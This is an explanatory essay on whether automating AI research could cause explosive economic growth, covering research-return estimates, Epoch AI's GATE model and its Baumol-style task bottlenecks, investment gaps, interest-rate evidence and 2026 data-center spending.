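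Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, then worked out how such loops combine. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises yearly progress in software by 0.7% and in chips by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises yearly progress in chips by 0.7% and in software by 0.4%. Neither field would accelerate alone, because 0.7 is below 1. Together they would, because a 1% improvement in both raises progress in each by 1.1%. The paper also includes a loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely, but the result means that an explosion does not require software returns above 1.

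Those returns remain uncertain. Chan and colleagues use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the same years and may explain some of the progress.

Chan and colleagues use the average of these estimates to calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. That average has λ = 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. In his 2023 model, Davidson assumed that doubling the number of researchers would less than double the pace. With the same r but λ = 0.7, the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

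Chips for experiments could be a tighter limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well research labor can replace computing power and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labor replaces computing power easily. In the other, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, extra researchers are of almost no use without extra chips.

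*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) questions the research equation's use of one number for all software progress. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of the same AI, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. If research needs every kind of task, additional copies help less and less until AI can do the tasks that still require people.

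### How much AI speeds up AI research

By 2026 AI was doing a large part of the work at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI announced that it had met its September 2026 goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

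AI's effect on the pace of progress is less clear. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while a figure from Anthropic was about four times. They also estimate that research effort has roughly tripled every year while algorithmic progress has stayed steady. A one-time gain of 1.4 to 2 times therefore equals only about four to eight months of the usual growth in effort. AI could contribute that much without visibly changing the trend.

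Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the feedback could already sustain acceleration without more staff or chips. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Each additional point on the index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. They estimate that r = 1, which means this efficiency gain takes about 15% more research effort, so each point must make research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. They estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, or 60% of what is needed, and that this effect has recently been rising.

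The conclusion depends on r. At r = 1.7, within the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, 9% would be just about enough. However, OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher. To settle this, companies would have to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the last of these.

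## The GATE model and the gap between predicted and actual investment

Davidson's model assumes a growth rate for AI investment, so it cannot show whether investors are spending too much or too little. In March 2025 Epoch AI published GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model that calculates the right amount of investment from the value of automation. *GATE* (2025) sets out the equations. With default settings, the calculated investment for 2025 is dozens of times what companies actually spent on AI.

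### From spending to automation to output

GATE has three modules. The AI development module turns money into effective compute. Research on chips makes new ones cheaper, while research on software makes all chips, including existing ones, more productive. Chips lose 30% of their value a year, and building them quickly costs much more. At the default settings, adding chips at a rate that would double the stock in a year costs ten times the ordinary price, and adding them three times as fast costs a hundred times.

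The automation module links training compute to the share of tasks AI can do, much as Davidson's model does. The remaining compute runs "digital workers", each of which does as much work on a task as one person. The hardest tasks take about a billion times as much computation to run as the easiest.

In the macroeconomic module, people, digital workers and ordinary capital produce output. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, and AI investment in chips, chip research and software research. The planner chooses the plan that maximizes the total value of people's consumption over the whole future, discounting later years by 5% a year and valuing extra consumption less as people get richer. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop.

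No such planner exists, but the result still matters for real markets. The economist Ben Golub explains in a review for Epoch AI that competing investors would arrive at the same plan if markets were complete enough, except that they would ignore any research benefits they couldn't charge for.

### How the remaining tasks limit output

GATE combines all the tasks in the economy into one quantity of effective labor, T:

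T = (∫₀¹ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Here Tᵢ is the amount of human and digital labor on task i. The substitution parameter ρ measures how well more work on one task can make up for less on another. Its default value is −0.65, in the middle of a range based on published estimates. When ρ is negative, even unlimited work on some tasks cannot make up for a shortage on the others, which is the Baumol effect.

If AI does 30% of tasks at no cost, labor on those tasks is unlimited. Because ρ is negative, Tᵢ^ρ falls to zero for them, and only the other 70% count. If displaced workers do not move to other tasks, effective labor rises to 0.7^(1/ρ), or 1.7 times its original level. If they spread evenly over the remaining tasks, it rises to 0.7^(1/ρ − 1), or 2.5 times. With ρ at −0.5 and unlimited labor on a third of tasks, the first formula gives 2.25, which matches the paper's example. Davidson's upper limit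 has the same form as the second formula, with slightly weaker bottlenecks.

| Share of tasks automated at no cost | Maximum effective labor if workers move | Maximum if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.4 times |
| 90% | about 350 times | 35 times |

Output rises by less at first because it also depends on capital. In the default version it is proportional to T^0.65 × K^0.35, where K is the capital stock. With capital fixed, automating 30% of tasks raises output at most 1.8-fold if workers move and 1.4-fold if they do not. Output achieves the full 2.5-fold or 1.7-fold increase only after capital has grown by the same factor.

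These are limits on the level of output, and growth toward them can be very fast. A 2.5-fold rise over four years means growth of about 25% a year, while the same rise over 20 years means less than 5%. If automation stopped at 30%, the extra growth would end once output reached the limit. But as long as automation continues, each further step raises the limit by a larger factor than the last.

Anyone who expects Baumol effects to prevent explosive growth therefore has to argue that automation will be slow or incomplete, or that tasks are much harder to substitute for one another than GATE assumes. With the substitution parameter ρ at −5, the lowest value the model allows, automating 90% of tasks raises effective labor only 16-fold, even if workers move to the remaining tasks.

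### The model's forecasts for growth and investment

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in GATE's default run exceeds 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, more than the 19% needed to double output in four years. Growth above 30% requires AI to automate 50% to 70% of tasks. When it announced the model, Epoch AI reported growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the usual 3%, or 6% to 60% a year. In GATE, the world could therefore go through Christiano's four-year doubling without ever reaching a one-year doubling, partly because the model leaves out technical progress outside AI, which could make growth faster.

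The model's dates are much less believable. The default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which astonished the hosts of the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, call this growth "extremely unlikely". They therefore tried three changes together: the planner assumed only a tenth of the true effect of research spending, assumed a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and could not move displaced workers to other tasks. Growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

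GATE's recommended investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of GWP. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do all of their work. If reaching full automation a year sooner is worth about $50 trillion, spending $25 trillion pays off when it saves more than six months, ignoring discounting. Undervaluing research barely changed the initial investment. Adding a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% reduced it to about 15% of GWP.

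The $25 trillion figure overstates how many more chips the planner wants, because most of the money would go toward building them quickly. If the existing stock of AI chips were worth $300 billion (an illustrative figure), then under GATE's cost equation, spending $25 trillion to expand it within a year would buy chips that ordinarily cost about $600 billion. The planner accepts prices around 40 times the normal level because it is certain that full automation is coming.

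### Why actual investment is so much lower

Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The usual explanation is that developers cannot capture all the benefits of their research, but in their own test this explains almost none of the gap. Golub doubts that companies do too little AI research, because companies ignore the risks it creates for other people as well as the benefits. Competition for a future monopoly might also make them spend too much. More investment could therefore raise output without being good for society.

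Investors may instead doubt that AI will ever automate most work. But even with a 50% chance that automation stops at 30%, the recommended investment in the model is still 15% of GWP. For doubt to explain what investors actually spend, they would have to be far more pessimistic than that or expect automation much later. Potlogea and Ho add that investors may fear future regulation or heavy taxes on their profits, and may not know what robots for physical work will cost.

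Errors in the model probably explain most of the gap. GATE assumes that enough computation will eventually automate any task, and that software can replace people in physical work without robots. It also leaves out data shortages and the time companies need to adopt new technology. Epoch AI advises users to rely on GATE for general patterns and warns that its exact figures are unreliable. Two Epoch AI researchers gave a much lower forecast, based on extending current trends, on the organization's podcast in 2025. They expected growth to reach 10% a year by 2035, and thought yearly spending on AI could plausibly reach trillions of dollars around 2030.

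Golub's main criticism is that ρ stays constant however capable AI becomes. AI that does routine work may at first make experienced employees more valuable, then later replace or supervise them. Bottlenecks could therefore weaken or strengthen at different stages, changing the path of growth. He still praises the model for giving weight to bottlenecks and for distinguishing better software, which improves every chip, from better hardware, which improves only new ones.

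### The test from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had already tried to infer investors' expectations from a different number in January 2023. In the standard theory of saving, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

r = δ + σg

where g is expected growth, δ is the rate at which people discount the future, and σ measures how much they want steady consumption. People who expect to be very rich soon have little reason to save. The same goes for people who expect to be dead, which raises δ. Borrowers would therefore have to offer higher interest whether investors expected AI to bring abundance or extinction.

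If δ is 1% and σ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the real rate from 3% to 31%. GATE's default settings imply a rate of about 38% if consumption grows by 23% a year. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the market was badly wrong.

By March 2026 the rate had risen to 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said this was still within the historical range and far below where it would be if markets expected 30% growth soon. He thought AI companies' borrowing for data centers was probably already raising rates, so the increase may not reflect expectations of much faster growth.

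News about AI seems to have pushed rates the other way. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US bond yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell mostly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate, the real interest rate expected once temporary disturbances have passed. Most US estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around AI releases.

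In the simple theory, falling interest rates mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. But AI could also lower rates by enriching shareholders while making others worry about their wages and save more. In the model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), which includes differences between households, the safe interest rate falls to almost zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Low rates may therefore mean that investors doubt AI will transform the economy, or that many savers expect the gains to go to someone else. Andrews and Farboodi also cite work by Wachter and Wachter, who infer high but very uncertain growth expectations from technology companies' spending.

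### Investment and growth in late 2026

*The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that US businesses' investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-center buildings equaled 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX were together making capital investments at a rate of $1 trillion a year, three times the rate at the start of 2025.

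A trillion dollars is a little under 1% of world output. The total includes some things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out chip factories, researchers' pay and other companies' data centers. It is still a useful guide to scale:

| | AI investment as a share of world output |
|---|---|
| GATE, default run for 2025 | 24% |
| GATE, with undervalued research and investor doubt | about 15% |
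| Capital spending of the six companies, third quarter of 2026 | just under 1% |

Investors evidently decided that their early-2025 spending was too low, which gives some support to the claim of underinvestment. But their spending is still very far below GATE's figures, and the model's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 depended on investment that never happened. Christiano's 2021 forecast of trillions a year looks closer, although he meant spending on research, and most of this money buys equipment and buildings.

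Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth can be misleading because GDP includes only domestic production. Suppose a company spends $100 on servers, including $90 on imported parts. Investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the $90 of imports, so GDP rises by only $10. Estimates based on investment alone include the full $100, so AI can easily appear to account for most of a quarter's growth.

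In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn corrected for imports in the third quarter of 2026, using the government's second estimate of GDP. That estimate revised both AI-related investment and AI-related imports upward, and their contributions to growth largely canceled out. His investment figure includes ordinary software but excludes the construction of data centers and power stations, which uses more American labor and materials. AI investment therefore probably added something to US growth, but much less than the gross figures suggest.

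Imports cancel out for the world as a whole, because American chip imports are exports from Taiwan or South Korea. The six companies' extra spending since the start of 2025 comes to about 0.6% of world output, or roughly a third of a percentage point a year. Some of that increase reflects higher prices for scarce chips and memory, so it contributes less to real growth.

Building data centers adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. If the six companies kept spending $1 trillion a year, their investment would keep output higher but would not make it grow any further. The explosive growth in GATE comes from using AI to do people's work. The model also has investment rising well before AI produces much, so a construction boom with little effect on productivity could be either an early stage of the process it describes or an investment that later proves to be a mistake.

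### Why capacity is not output

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. This is well above the yearly tripling of AI output that separates slow from fast takeoff in Christiano's simple model. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is about 0.1% of world output. If AI output started at that level and grew 4.6-fold a year, total output would begin its first one-year doubling after about four years, without a four-year doubling first. But Epoch expects capacity growth to slow, and output may not grow as fast as capacity.

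Companies use some of their chips to train models and run experiments, which doesn't immediately produce anything for customers. More capacity also makes each unit of AI work cheaper. At Shulman's historical rate of 15% more revenue per doubling of computing power, a 4.6-fold increase in computing power would raise revenue by only about 36%. AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than that, probably because better models can do more kinds of work.

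The task formula shows why the range of tasks AI can do matters. Suppose AI has automated 30% of tasks and already supplies ten times as much labor on them as people once did, while displaced workers have not moved to other tasks. Multiplying the digital labor by 4.6 then raises effective labor by only about 9%, because the other 70% of tasks limit output. Automating more tasks would raise that limit, but figures for computing capacity do not measure how many tasks AI can do.
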